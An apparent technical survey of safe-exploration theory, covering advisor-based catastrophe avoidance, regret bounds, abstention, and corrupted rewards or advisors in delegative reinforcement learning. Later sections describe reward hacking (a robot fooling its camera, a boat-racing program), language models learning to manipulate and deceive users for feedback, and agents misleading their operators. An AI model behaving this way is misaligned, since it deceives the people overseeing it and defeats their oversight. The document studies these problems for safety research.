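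Kosoy offers this as a sketch, not a theorem. It assumes that predictions made without any malign hypotheses are safe, an assumption she would still like to see justified formally. The commenter accepted the count for a person who always answers the same way, but expected something like (m/q)² for one whose answers vary. He also thought there was a significant probability that m/q is 2^100 or more, which would make even the smaller count far too large to use. Kosoy was more optimistic that a well-chosen prior could keep the ratio manageable.

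## Avoiding catastrophe without a prior over environments

Kosoy's regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses, and her agent can suffer permanent harm if the true hypothesis is not among them. Some other work on irreparable mistakes also relies on the agent's beliefs. An early post, *Online learning 3: adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, shows sublinear regret with a sublinear number of exploration steps, but assumes that the learner's beliefs about the risk of catastrophe contain "some grain of truth". Ebtekar and Cohen use a universal prior. They prove that their agent, when it acts by itself, will not trigger any given simple event until an advisor has done so, but they leave computable approximations to future work. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs no beliefs about the environment, only a class of policies that includes the advisor's and a way to measure how similar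 two inputs are.

### Survival as a product

At each step t, the agent sees an input x and takes an action y. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T steps:

P(survival) = μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

This is the chain rule of probability, so the risks at different steps do not have to be independent. The payoff function can change from step to step, even in response to what the agent has done.

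Since the agent never observes a payoff, it learns only from the advisor, whose policy π is also the benchmark:

Regret = E[log P(advisor survives) − log P(agent survives)]

A regret of 0.01 means the agent's chance of survival is typically about 99% of the advisor's. Plaut and colleagues also prove their results for additive regret, the sum of the gaps between the advisor's and the agent's payoffs.

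Both definitions evaluate the advisor on the inputs the agent actually encounters, so the regret does not include the harm from steering into a situation that is dangerous even for the advisor. Plaut and colleagues close this gap when they extend the result to reward.

### Similar inputs, similar advice

Local generalization lets the agent reuse the advisor's answer for an input x′ on another input x, with a loss of at most L times the distance between them. For example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, reusing the doctor's answer adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

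If the danger rose abruptly at 3 mm, the assumption could fail when size is measured in millimetres. A better scale would place these two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know that scale or the value of L, as long as it can find the distance from the current input to the nearest stored input. Plaut and colleagues consider this easier than designing the scale, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure a suitable distance.

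The assumption holds if the advisor always takes the safest action and each action's payoff changes by at most L times the distance between inputs. Suppose the advisor takes action a on x′ and would take action b on x. Then a is at least as safe as b on x′. Moving from x′ to x can lower the payoff of a by at most L times the distance and raise the payoff of b by at most the same amount, so a is worse than b on x by at most 2L times the distance.

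### Policies simple enough to learn

The impossibility proof, which uses many narrow sections, shows that similarity alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the advisor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. One sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension together with smooth inputs.

Threshold rules show why smoothness matters. Such a rule takes action 1 if the input exceeds some cutoff between 0 and 1, and action 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, but an adversary can still force mistakes forever by always picking the midpoint of the range where the cutoff could lie and declaring the learner's prediction wrong. Each round only halves the range, so the adversary never runs out of inputs.

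If inputs are smooth, the adversary can choose only a distribution for the next input, and no region's probability can exceed 1/σ times its share of the space. With σ = 0.1, a region that fills a millionth of the space has a probability of at most one in 100,000. The adversary can still change the distribution in response to the agent.

For arbitrary inputs, the class must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class fits every answer. It is infinite for threshold rules.

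### A weighted vote and a distance check

Before the agent starts, the designer replaces the class with a finite list on which at least one policy nearly always agrees with the advisor. The agent then runs Hedge, a standard method that gives each listed policy a weight and follows policies in proportion to their weights. All weights are equal at first. The designer also sets a query probability p and a distance threshold r. At each step, the agent does the following:

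1. With probability p, query the advisor at random, lower the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer more than the best one does, and select a policy that fits the answer best.
2. If there was no random query, draw a policy in proportion to the weights.
3. Look up the selected policy's action, and find the nearest stored input on which the advisor took that same action.
4. If that input is more than r away, or there is none, take the advisor's action, querying if necessary, and store the input with the answer. If it is within r, take the selected policy's action.

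Suppose r is 0.2 mm in the X-ray example, and the agent has stored a 3.0 mm spot that the doctor ignored and a 3.6 mm spot that the doctor referred for surgery. The next spot measures 3.1 mm. If the drawn policy's action is to ignore it, the nearest stored spot that the doctor ignored is 0.1 mm away, so the agent ignores it without asking. If the action is to refer it, the nearest one the doctor referred is 0.5 mm away, so the agent asks. It asks even though the 3.0 mm spot is very similar, because the doctor's decision to ignore that spot does not show that surgery would be safe.

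This avoids a Bayesian posterior over environments but still requires a lot of computation. For a class with VC dimension d, the list can have up to (41/rⁿ)^d policies, where n is the input's dimension. With r = 0.0001 and n = 1, that is 410,000 policies for d = 1 and about 7 × 10¹⁶ for d = 3. Plaut and colleagues hope to adapt faster methods from ordinary online learning that don't go through the whole list at every step.

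### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

The regret bound multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest loss one mistake can cause. A mistake is a step on which the selected policy's action differs from the advisor's. A known result for Hedge with random queries bounds the expected number of mistakes by about 1/p², ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the policy class and σ.

The distance check limits the cost. If the agent takes action a without asking, the advisor must have taken a on some stored input at most r away. By local generalization, the payoff of a is at most Lr below that of the advisor's action, even if a is the wrong choice. The regret is therefore at most about

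(1/p²) × Lr

With one-dimensional inputs, L = 1, and a million steps, the recommended settings are p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. The agent then makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.01.

The agent needs both components. If it only voted, any of its 100 mistakes could be fatal. If it only checked distances, it might be wrong on nearly all of the million steps, and the risks could add up to about 100, making catastrophe practically certain. Reducing r enough to prevent this would take more than a million queries. The same problem can arise if the advisor's policy is not in the class, because the agent may then keep making mistakes at a constant rate. The approach therefore still needs realizability, but for the advisor's policy instead of the environment.

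The agent never sees payoffs, so they can affect its choices only through the inputs it receives. For a given sequence of inputs and actions, the same bound applies to every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. A hospital could define a catastrophe as a missed tumor or as a fatal operation, and the bound would hold for either definition.

### Why the queries need a new packing argument

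The agent makes about pT random queries. One would normally use a packing argument to bound the number of queries that the distance check triggers, since a bounded region can contain at most about (diameter/r)ⁿ points that are all more than r apart.

However, these queries can be closer together than r. In the X-ray example, the agent may ask about the 3.1 mm spot because the drawn policy would refer it. If the doctor ignores it, the store has two ignored spots only 0.1 mm apart. Further bad draws could add many more between them.

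Plaut and colleagues solve this by splitting queries according to whether the selected policy was right. If it was wrong, the query counts as a mistake, and the Hedge bound already limits the number of mistakes. If it was right, the new input is more than r from every stored input on which the advisor took the same action. These queries therefore form a packing for each action, and the ordinary limit applies. With more than two actions, the agent runs a copy of the algorithm for each action, which multiplies the bounds on regret and queries by the number of actions.

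### The rates, and the effect of dimension

The designer sets p = T^(−1/(4n+2)) and r = T^(−2/(2n+1)). The resulting rates, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Regret thus goes to zero, and queries grow more slowly than T. The following figures assume that L and all other factors equal 1.

| Input dimension n | Steps T | Threshold r | Mistakes | Regret | Queries |
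|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 32 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 0.14 | 3 | 0.37 | 610 million |

An agent that runs for a million steps asks the advisor on 10% of them in one dimension and on 72% in ten. In ten dimensions, the share falls to 10% only when T reaches 10⁴². Halving the regret requires a horizon 8 times as long in one dimension and about 2 million times as long in ten.

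For VC dimension 1 and uniformly random inputs, including the omitted constants from the proof raises the additive regret bound at a million steps from 0.01 to about 0.14 in one dimension. In ten dimensions the bound is above 9. If the agent's logarithmic regret were that large, its chance of survival would be less than a ten-thousandth of the advisor's.

The query bound also includes the diameter of the input set, raised to the power n. For a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, this factor is 100,000, and the limit on distance-triggered queries exceeds the number of steps, T, until T reaches about 10¹⁰⁵. The agent starts with no answers, so it has to collect them across the whole input space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably.

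In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues generalize the proof to other online learning algorithms. They also make better use of the assumption that the advisor's policy is in the class, which reduces the number of mistakes from about 1/p² to about 1/p. Regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), and queries grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps in one dimension, this means about 32,000 queries instead of 100,000, but a regret of 0.03 instead of 0.01. In ten dimensions, the agent still asks about 530,000 times for the same number of steps.

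### A more direct method on a line

An appendix to the first paper by Plaut and colleagues gives a method that works even if an adversary picks every input, provided that inputs are one-dimensional and the advisor's policy divides the line into at most K segments with one action each. For a threshold rule, K = 2.

The agent divides the line into buckets of width 1/g. It asks the advisor once in each bucket it visits and then reuses the answer there. After T/g steps in a bucket, the agent splits the bucket in half and asks again if an input falls in a half without an answer.

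Mistakes can happen only in buckets that contain a point where the advisor's action changes. Near such a point, the agent loses at most L/g per step for T/g steps, then half as much per step for the next T/g, and so on. These losses add up to at most 2LT/g², and there are fewer than K such points, so the additive regret is at most

2LKT / g²

For a threshold rule with inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a million steps, setting g = T^(3/4), or about 31,600, gives a regret of at most 0.004 with at most about 158,000 queries. These figures include all constants. Ordinary online learning is impossible for threshold rules against such an adversary, so an advisor and local generalization can make a problem easier as well as safer. But this agent needs the coordinates of its inputs, whereas the voting agent needs only distances.

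### Why a longer plan can carry less total risk

Total regret can fall as T grows, even though a longer run has more opportunities for disaster, because the theorem compares agents that the designer has tuned for different horizons. Within a single run, the accumulated risk never goes down. According to the one-dimensional figures, an agent with a billion steps makes ten times as many mistakes as one with a million. But it makes over 300 times as many requests to the advisor and uses a threshold a hundredth as large, so each mistake carries a hundredth of the risk. Its total risk is therefore a tenth of the other agent's.

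Plaut and colleagues note that a designer who does not know T can still restart the algorithm as in ordinary online learning, doubling the horizon each time. This keeps the number of queries sublinear, but the regret from the early rounds remains, so the total stays bounded but no longer falls to zero. In one dimension, ignoring logarithms, each round adds about 79% as much regret as the one before, so the total is at most about five times the regret of the first round. If the first round lasts a million steps and has a regret of 0.01, the total stays below 0.05 however long the agent runs.

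### The advisor's own risk

All these bounds concern the risk that the agent adds to the advisor's. The proof for logarithmic regret requires the advisor's payoff to stay above some positive minimum, which rules out only an abysmal advisor, and the bound is inversely proportional to that minimum. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should use an advisor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, perhaps nobody should deploy the system. The advisor must be even safer over a longer horizon, because the advisor's own risk accumulates even as the agent's added regret shrinks.

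Where no advisor is available, an agent may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The existing policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that input. Unlike the agent with an advisor, this one observes a noisy reward whenever it acts. It explores only within a trusted region around the familiar input and stops acting where the evidence shows harm. Liaw and Plaut prove sublinear regret for inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, although the bound grows exponentially with the dimension.

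They also prove that caution cannot help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs are at distance T from the familiar one, and acting either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 1 − LT. Trying even once would lose about LT in the bad case, and never trying would lose T in the good case, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

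## From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when moves cannot be undone

An agent may avoid every catastrophe without earning any reward, like a delivery robot that never leaves its charger. Plaut and colleagues add reward to the problem in their 2025 paper, published in final form in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They prove that their agent earns nearly as much reward as its advisor while asking for help on an ever smaller share of steps, even when the MDP has infinitely many states and some moves are irreversible. They think this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while needing less and less help in an unknown environment without resets.

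The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one learning problem into a guarantee for a harder one. It starts from a learner that sees the right answer after every step and never faces irreversible harm. The first reduction makes answers scarce, the second adds catastrophes, and the third adds reward.

### Learning from a random sample of answers

The starting point is a learner that predicts the advisor's action and then always finds out what the advisor would have done. If the advisor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

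To save queries, the agent asks with probability k/T at each step and shows the learner only the steps on which it asked. The learner picks its action before it sees the answer, and whether the agent asks does not depend on the input. The queried steps are therefore a fair sample of all steps, and if the learner makes at most M mistakes on them, the expected total is at most

(T/k) × M

For example, suppose the agent asks on 31,600 of a million steps and the learner is wrong on 10 of those. The learner is then wrong on about 316 of the million steps.

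For many standard learners, the bound on mistakes grows like the square root of the number of answers, which is too fast here. It would allow at least √T mistakes over the whole run. To keep the total harm small, the agent could count two inputs as similar only if they were less than about 1/√T apart. In two or more dimensions, covering the input space that finely could take T queries or more. The logarithmic bound avoids this problem, but it holds only if the advisor's policy is in the class.

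### Making the learner safe

The agent then applies the distance check from the 2024 algorithm, with threshold r, to the learner's suggestions. The earlier proof covered only one learner, but the new proof covers any learner that chooses its action without seeing the current answer.

Because of the check, the agent sometimes overrides the learner, and later inputs may depend on what the agent did, so the learner's guarantee might no longer apply. Plaut and colleagues give the learner a simulated history in which the agent took every action the learner suggested. They show that a smooth adversary could have produced this history, so the limit on mistakes still holds.

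As before, local generalization limits the added risk from each mistake to Lr. With n-dimensional inputs, the designer sets

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1))

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and its catastrophe regret is T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is subconstant.

### Worse states and worse actions

Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the advisor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, with both starting from the same state. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the advisor takes the safe action in the mirror-image environment and the agent takes the fatal one, the agent's regret is T − 1.

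The agent can fall behind because it ends up in worse states or because it acts worse in the states it is in. To separate the two, Plaut and colleagues ask what the advisor would earn in the agent's states. If s* is the advisor's state, s the agent's state, a the agent's action, and π the advisor's policy, then at each step

expected loss = E[r(s*, π(s*)) − r(s, π(s))] + E[r(s, π(s)) − r(s, a)]

The left-hand difference is the state-based loss and the right-hand one is the action-based loss. After a fatal first move in the mirror-image environment, the action-based loss is zero forever because every action in the ruined state earns 0, but the state-based loss is 1 per step. Regret relative to prior errors counts only the action-based loss, so it does not reflect the damage.

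The action-based part is at most the number of mistakes, because the agent loses at most 1 each time its action differs from the advisor's. If the reward function also satisfies local generalization, the agent loses at most Lr per mistake, and this part is at most R, the bound on catastrophe regret.

For the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues bound how far the agent can drift from the advisor's course:

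1. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the probability that the advisor is in the set and the probability that the agent is. Both start in the same way, so Δ is initially 0.
2. If the agent followed the advisor's policy for one step, Δ could not grow. It can grow only to the extent that the agent's action leads to different next states than the advisor's action would have done from the same state.
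3. For any set X of next states, the probability of landing in X can serve as a payoff in the catastrophe model, as though missing X were the catastrophe. The total growth of Δ is then the catastrophe regret for some sequence of such payoffs, so it is at most R.
4. Since Δ never exceeds R and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the state-based loss is at most R per step, or TR in total.

Adding the action-based part gives

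reward regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

The factor T + 1 appears because an irreversible mistake can keep losing reward until the end of the run. Suppose T = 1,000,000, n = 1 and all constants equal 1. The agent makes about 32 mistakes, each with at most a 0.1% chance of leading to a different state than the advisor's action would have. Even if any such departure happened at the start and lost all the reward, a total risk of 3.2% would mean an average loss of about 32,000 units. At a trillion steps, R is 0.001, so the loss is at most about 0.1% of the available reward.

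If R stayed at 3.2% however large T was, the bound would grow linearly, at 3.2% of T. Reward regret can therefore be sublinear only because catastrophe regret is subconstant. When T is unknown, restarting the algorithm with ever longer horizons does not give the same guarantee, because the risk from the early rounds remains and multiplying it by T + 1 gives a linear bound. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how long the agent will run.

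### Why the same algorithm works

The agent needs no new instructions to pursue reward. As in the 2024 model, the safety bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, because the agent never observes payoffs. The sets in step 3 can be chosen afterwards, in the proof, and the designer never has to work out what they are.

An agent that must be nearly as safe as its advisor under every allowed definition of catastrophe has to end up in nearly the same places as the advisor. The robot at its charger is safe if the catastrophe is falling down the stairs. But the catastrophe can also be defined as failing to reach the loading dock, and then the robot does badly if its advisor would have gone there.

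The algorithm also would not use reward observations, so Plaut and colleagues leave them out of the model.

### The final bound

Theorem 10 in the paper combines the three reductions. It covers policy classes of finite VC dimension with smooth inputs, and classes of finite Littlestone dimension with arbitrary inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of queries are at most of order

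T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The following figures are for a million steps, again with all other factors equal to 1.

| Quantity | Formula | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 31,600 | 534,000 |
| Mistakes | T^(1/(2n+2)) | 32 | 1.9 |
| Distance threshold r | T^(−1/(n+1)) | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Catastrophe regret | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 0.032 | 0.53 |
| Reward regret | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 31,600 | 534,000 |

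In one dimension, the agent asks on about 3% of steps and loses at most about 3% of the available reward. In ten dimensions, both figures are 53%. Reaching 10% takes 10,000 steps in one dimension and 10²² steps in ten. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every error is recoverable. Irreversible moves therefore need not make the exponent worse when the agent can ask an advisor.

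The omitted factors are large. Suppose n, L and the VC dimension are all 1 and no region of states is ever more than twice as likely as its size suggests. With the constants from the proof, the bound for a million steps is about 880 mistakes and a loss of 88% of the available reward. The bound on the loss falls to 10% at around 40 billion steps, by which point the agent asks for help on only about 0.2% of them. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because the agent takes a weighted vote over up to (41T)^d policies for VC dimension d, which is 41 million for d = 1 and a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

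Local generalization is also more demanding in an MDP, where it applies to the next state. If s and s′ are close, the advisor's action for s′ must lead from s to nearly the same distribution of next states as the advisor's action for s. The two distributions are compared by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set, regardless of how far apart the next states are. If a robot moves exactly as commanded, steering at 10 degrees and steering at 11 degrees lead to different positions, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, even if the positions are a centimeter apart. The assumption then fails for any L wherever the advisor switches from one angle to the other. It can hold if the movements are noisy enough for the two sets of outcomes to overlap.

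### Three kinds of outside help

According to Plaut and colleagues, only two earlier papers had used outside help to bound the loss of reward in MDPs with irreversible moves: Kosoy's 2019 paper and *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann, Ortner and Mannor, 2019). In the second, the learner specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, a sample of what happens when somebody runs that policy. A roll-out shows the learner where its own policy would lead, whereas an advisor shows it what to do instead. Roll-outs help against traps only if they take place somewhere harmless, such as a faithful simulator.

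In the table, H is Kosoy's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and her regret is a total over that horizon.

| | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space | Finite | Finite | Infinite, with distances between states |
| Prior knowledge | N hypotheses about environment and advisor, one of them true | No model of an advisor | A class of policies that includes the advisor's |
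| Condition on the helper | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Can run the policy that the learner specifies | Follows a fixed policy that carries over to similar states |
| Benchmark | The optimal policy | Their own measure, "active regret" | The advisor |
| Regret | H^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Queries | H^(1/4) | log T roll-out transitions | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Computation | A Bayesian posterior, and an optimal policy for each hypothesis | Tested on illustrative grid worlds | A vote over up to (41T)^d policies, and a nearest-neighbor search |

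For one-dimensional states, Plaut and colleagues' regret has the same exponent as Kosoy's, 3/4, but over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, their agent asks for help about 31,600 times, while Kosoy's delegates about 32 times. If Kosoy's agent has the right hypotheses, one action by the advisor can settle what is safe in every state. Plaut and colleagues' agent has to collect answers across the whole space because its distance check lets it reuse an answer only in nearby states.

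Maillard and colleagues' rates are the best of the three. Over a million steps, they give about 1,000 units of regret and 14 roll-out transitions, again ignoring constants. In their grid-world experiments, the algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard methods that explore by treating unfamiliar actions as promising. But their guarantee covers a large class of MDPs, not all, and Plaut and colleagues note that the bound grows with the number of states and contains another factor that depends on the environment.

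The benchmarks differ as well as the rates. Suppose an advisor always takes a safe route that earns 0.1 per step, although another safe route earns 0.9. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to earn 0.1, which counts as zero regret. If the advisor sometimes took the better route instead, Kosoy's agent could learn to earn nearly 0.9, because it sees the rewards and the advisor's varied choices show it several safe actions in the same state. An advisor with a fixed policy shows only one action per state. The agent then has no evidence that any other action is safe, so it could not use the rewards to improve on the advisor without taking a risk.

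In return, Plaut and colleagues' theorem covers an advisor who sometimes makes fatal mistakes, which Kosoy's theorem does not. If the advisor ends in ruin in 1% of runs, the agent's risk in the one-dimensional example above is at most about 4.2%.

### When there is nobody to ask

All three results assume that help is always available. In his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision. He expects that commercial pressure will lead people to do it anyway, and gives this as a reason to study caution without outside help. Even when an agent has a supervisor, the supervisor may respond too slowly, and the agent then has to behave safely while it waits.

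An advisor acts safely where the agent cannot and shows the agent which actions are safe. In the model of Liaw and Plaut, the agent can instead stay safe by abstaining for a reward of 0, but then it never learns what acting would have earned. It has to learn from the rewards it earns near the one familiar input where its existing policy is known to work, and L limits how fast those rewards can change with distance.

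Liaw and Plaut show that the agent must consider this distance before it first acts. Suppose acting earns 1 − L × distance, and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Any algorithm that always acts on the first step then has infinite expected regret. Waiting a fixed number of steps before first acting doesn't help, because the next input is just as likely to be far away. Standard bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action.

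Their own algorithm acts only on inputs within ln T of the familiar input, a distance of 13.8 for a million steps. With L = 1, the average reward in this region cannot fall much below −13.8, a loss that the agent can make up over a million steps. The algorithm divides the region into cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)), or 0.01 for n = 1, and records the average reward observed in each. It acts in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative, then always abstains there. Milder harm takes longer to detect. Ignoring the small allowance for variation within a cube, the agent needs about 100 times as many trials to detect a loss of 0.1 per step as a loss of 1, so it loses about ten times as much in total before it stops.

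Leaving out constants, the expected regret is at most

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

The right-hand term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining on distant inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the probability in this term goes to zero as T grows, so the total is sublinear. But even if no input is ever too far away, the bound for n = 1 only drops below T at about 25 million steps. Until then, it is no better than the guarantee for an agent that always abstains, which can miss at most 1 unit of reward per step.

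Earlier researchers who gave the agent a safe fallback usually assumed bounded harm per step and a fallback that met the safety requirement by a known margin. Liaw and Plaut need neither assumption, but their agent has to know L and the noise level, and its inputs must come independently from one distribution. Its actions therefore cannot affect later inputs, so there are no traps. An agent that loses T in one step cannot recover within T steps, but it could with a long enough future, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge. Their model also requires abstaining to be safe at every step, but a surgical robot that can decline to begin an operation may kill the patient if it stops halfway through.

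## Delegation when rewards or states can be corrupted

An agent with an advisor learns from its rewards and from the advisor's actions, and it may be able to corrupt both. Suppose a robot cleans an office, and its reward is a ceiling camera's score of how clean the floor looks. The robot can sweep, or it can hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera and get a perfect score however dirty the floor is. When the robot delegates, its advisor, an operator, takes over. The robot could mislead the operator with false reports or let an intruder use the operator's connection, and the actions it then observed would not show it how to clean well. A state is corrupt if the reward signal or the advisor's choices no longer carry the information they are meant to.

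Language models have learned to treat simulated users in a similar way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes four environments in which a model talks with a simulated user. Each round of training used thousands of conversations, with the top sixteenth by user feedback labeled good and the bottom sixteenth labeled bad. The models learned to identify users they could deceive or manipulate, and targeted them to get better feedback.

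### Rewards that report the wrong value

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state a true reward, which the designer cares about, and an observed reward, which the agent sees. A corruption function C connects them:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

Where the signal is accurate, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. Once the photograph is up, C_s turns every reward into 1. Regret counts only true rewards. The model also fits a program that other researchers trained to play a boat-racing game. The program collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race.

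If any corruption function is possible, no agent can learn the true rewards. Every environment has a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same thing. Suppose the robot sees a score of 1 both for sweeping and for the photograph. In one world sweeping is worth 1 and the photograph 0, and in the mirror image the values are swapped. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so in at least one of them it earns an average of 1/2 or less where it could have earned 1. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This example has no trap, since the robot can take the photograph down at any time, but its observations never show whether it should.

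The problem remains even under much more favorable assumptions. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and at least half of the states that may be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more. A Bayesian agent looks at all the rewards and settles in the state that seems best. But another environment in the class produces the same observations, and in that environment the chosen state has the lowest true reward while some other state has a true reward of 1. If n states may be corrupt, the worst-case loss per step is 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 states. Even an agent that knows about corruption and tries to maximize the true reward does this badly, because it has no data to distinguish the two environments.

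### Information from outside the state

The agents in these proofs observe a state's reward only while they are in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can also learn a state's reward from other states. For example, the cleaning robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone there what a photograph of a clean floor is worth. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent's average loss per step goes to zero provided it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, if the robot observes the photograph's value from three different states, at most one observation is false, so the majority is right.

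Some corruption can also be detected from the rewards themselves. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) show in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can cope with false rewards if they are "spiky" enough, which roughly means that they stand out from the rewards around them. A photograph that suddenly raises the score from 0.3 to 1 might stand out in this way, but a slow drift of the camera would not.

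The agent in Everitt and colleagues' proof collects the votes for a majority by walking at random until it has observed every state from every state that offers a view of it, including corrupt ones. This is harmless only because they assume the agent can always get back. A robot that has let an intruder onto the operator's line may have no way back, so it needs the information before it goes there. Delegation can supply that information, because when the operator takes over in an ordinary state and sweeps, the robot gets evidence about the photograph without hanging it up.

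### Corruption as an avoidable event

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, corruption is an irreversible event in the history of actions and observations. Kosoy's examples are sabotaging the channel between operator and agent, manipulating the operator, and replacing the operator with someone else. Only the advisor knows the reward in this setting, so if the advisor is corrupted, the agent loses its only evidence about what is good.

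Kosoy calls such an event avoidable if an agent could stay clear of it for a long time and give up almost nothing. Let t again be roughly the effective horizon. There must be a policy for each t, and a number of steps D(t), such that as t grows:

1. the policy's regret goes to zero,
2. D(t) grows faster than t, and
3. the probability that the event happens within D(t) steps goes to zero.

A break-in is avoidable in this sense if the robot can clean the office almost perfectly without opening the operator's line to strangers. The theorem does not apply if cleaning that well requires an open line.

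Kosoy then defines a pessimistic reward, which equals the true reward until the corruption happens. From then on, it stays at the lowest average reward any policy could get from that point, as if the agent had begun to work against its own goal. (The formula in the post gives one minus this value, but the explanation and the proof need the value itself.) Until the corruption happens, the advisor must be β-rational with respect to the pessimistic reward, meaning that actions that would lose much of this reward must be exponentially rare. After that, the advisor may do anything.

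Suppose t = 10,000 and β = 1,000, and a hijacked robot could at worst earn nothing. An operator who could otherwise earn the full reward may take an action that lets the intruder in at most e^(−1000) times as often as their favorite action. If an action has only a one in a thousand chance of letting the intruder in, its expected loss is about 0.001, and the operator may take it up to 0.37 times as often as their favorite.

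The theorem has the same condition on β and the same conclusion as the one for incorruptible advisors. The proof has four steps:

1. Replace the true reward in each hypothesis with the pessimistic one. The reward is now constant after the corruption, so nothing that anyone does afterwards matters.
2. Pretend that the advisor remains β-rational forever. The theorem for incorruptible advisors then provides an agent whose regret, in pessimistic rewards, goes to zero.
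3. Put the real advisor back. The agent's pessimistic total stays the same, because the real and the imaginary advisor differ only when the reward is already constant.
4. Return to the true reward. A policy's true total is never below its pessimistic total, and because the event is avoidable, the best pessimistic total is almost as high as the best true one. An agent close to the best pessimistic total is therefore close to the best true total as well.

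For example, if some near-optimal policy has a 1% chance of corruption within 10t steps, the pessimistic reward lowers its total by little more than 0.01. Everything after step 10t has a combined weight of only e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

### An advisor who fears the worst, and a brick

Kosoy herself considers it much too strong to require the advisor to act as if a corrupted agent would follow the worst possible policy. When the corruption happens, the agent may already know enough to notice it and carry on alone, and even an agent that relied only on its prior would usually do better than the worst policy. Her definition also ignores degrees of corruption, and it doesn't cover corruption that depends on random events the agent cannot observe.

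A commenter objected that the definition of an avoidable event is nearly empty when the event causes no lasting loss. In the commenter's example, a brick is certain to hit the agent in the face on round 2, although the agent could have dodged it, and being hit before round 3 still counts as avoidable. The commenter sets D(t) to 1, so the agent only has to escape the brick for one round. Kosoy's definition rules this out by requiring D(t) to grow faster than t. The hit is still avoidable under that definition, but the policy that shows this is one that dodges the brick.

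The commenter is nevertheless right that the guarantee gives little protection against such harms. It limits only regret, and a brick that takes away five steps' worth of reward lowers the total by just 0.0005 at t = 10,000, and by less at longer horizons. An agent that never avoided the brick could satisfy the theorem, as could a robot that deceived its operator for five steps and cleaned perfectly from then on.

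### Measuring the advisor's reluctance

*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (November 2017) drops both the avoidable event and the pessimistic reward. It instead assigns every action a number L that measures how reluctant the advisor is to take it:

P(a) = exp(−βL(a)) × P(a*)

where a* is again the advisor's most likely action. L is zero for a* and infinite for an action that the advisor never takes. For every policy, the expected discounted sum of L over time must be at least as large as the expected discounted sum of the true losses, apart from an error that goes to zero as t grows. The agent acts alone when some action has a low enough expected L, and otherwise delegates. The condition on β does not change.

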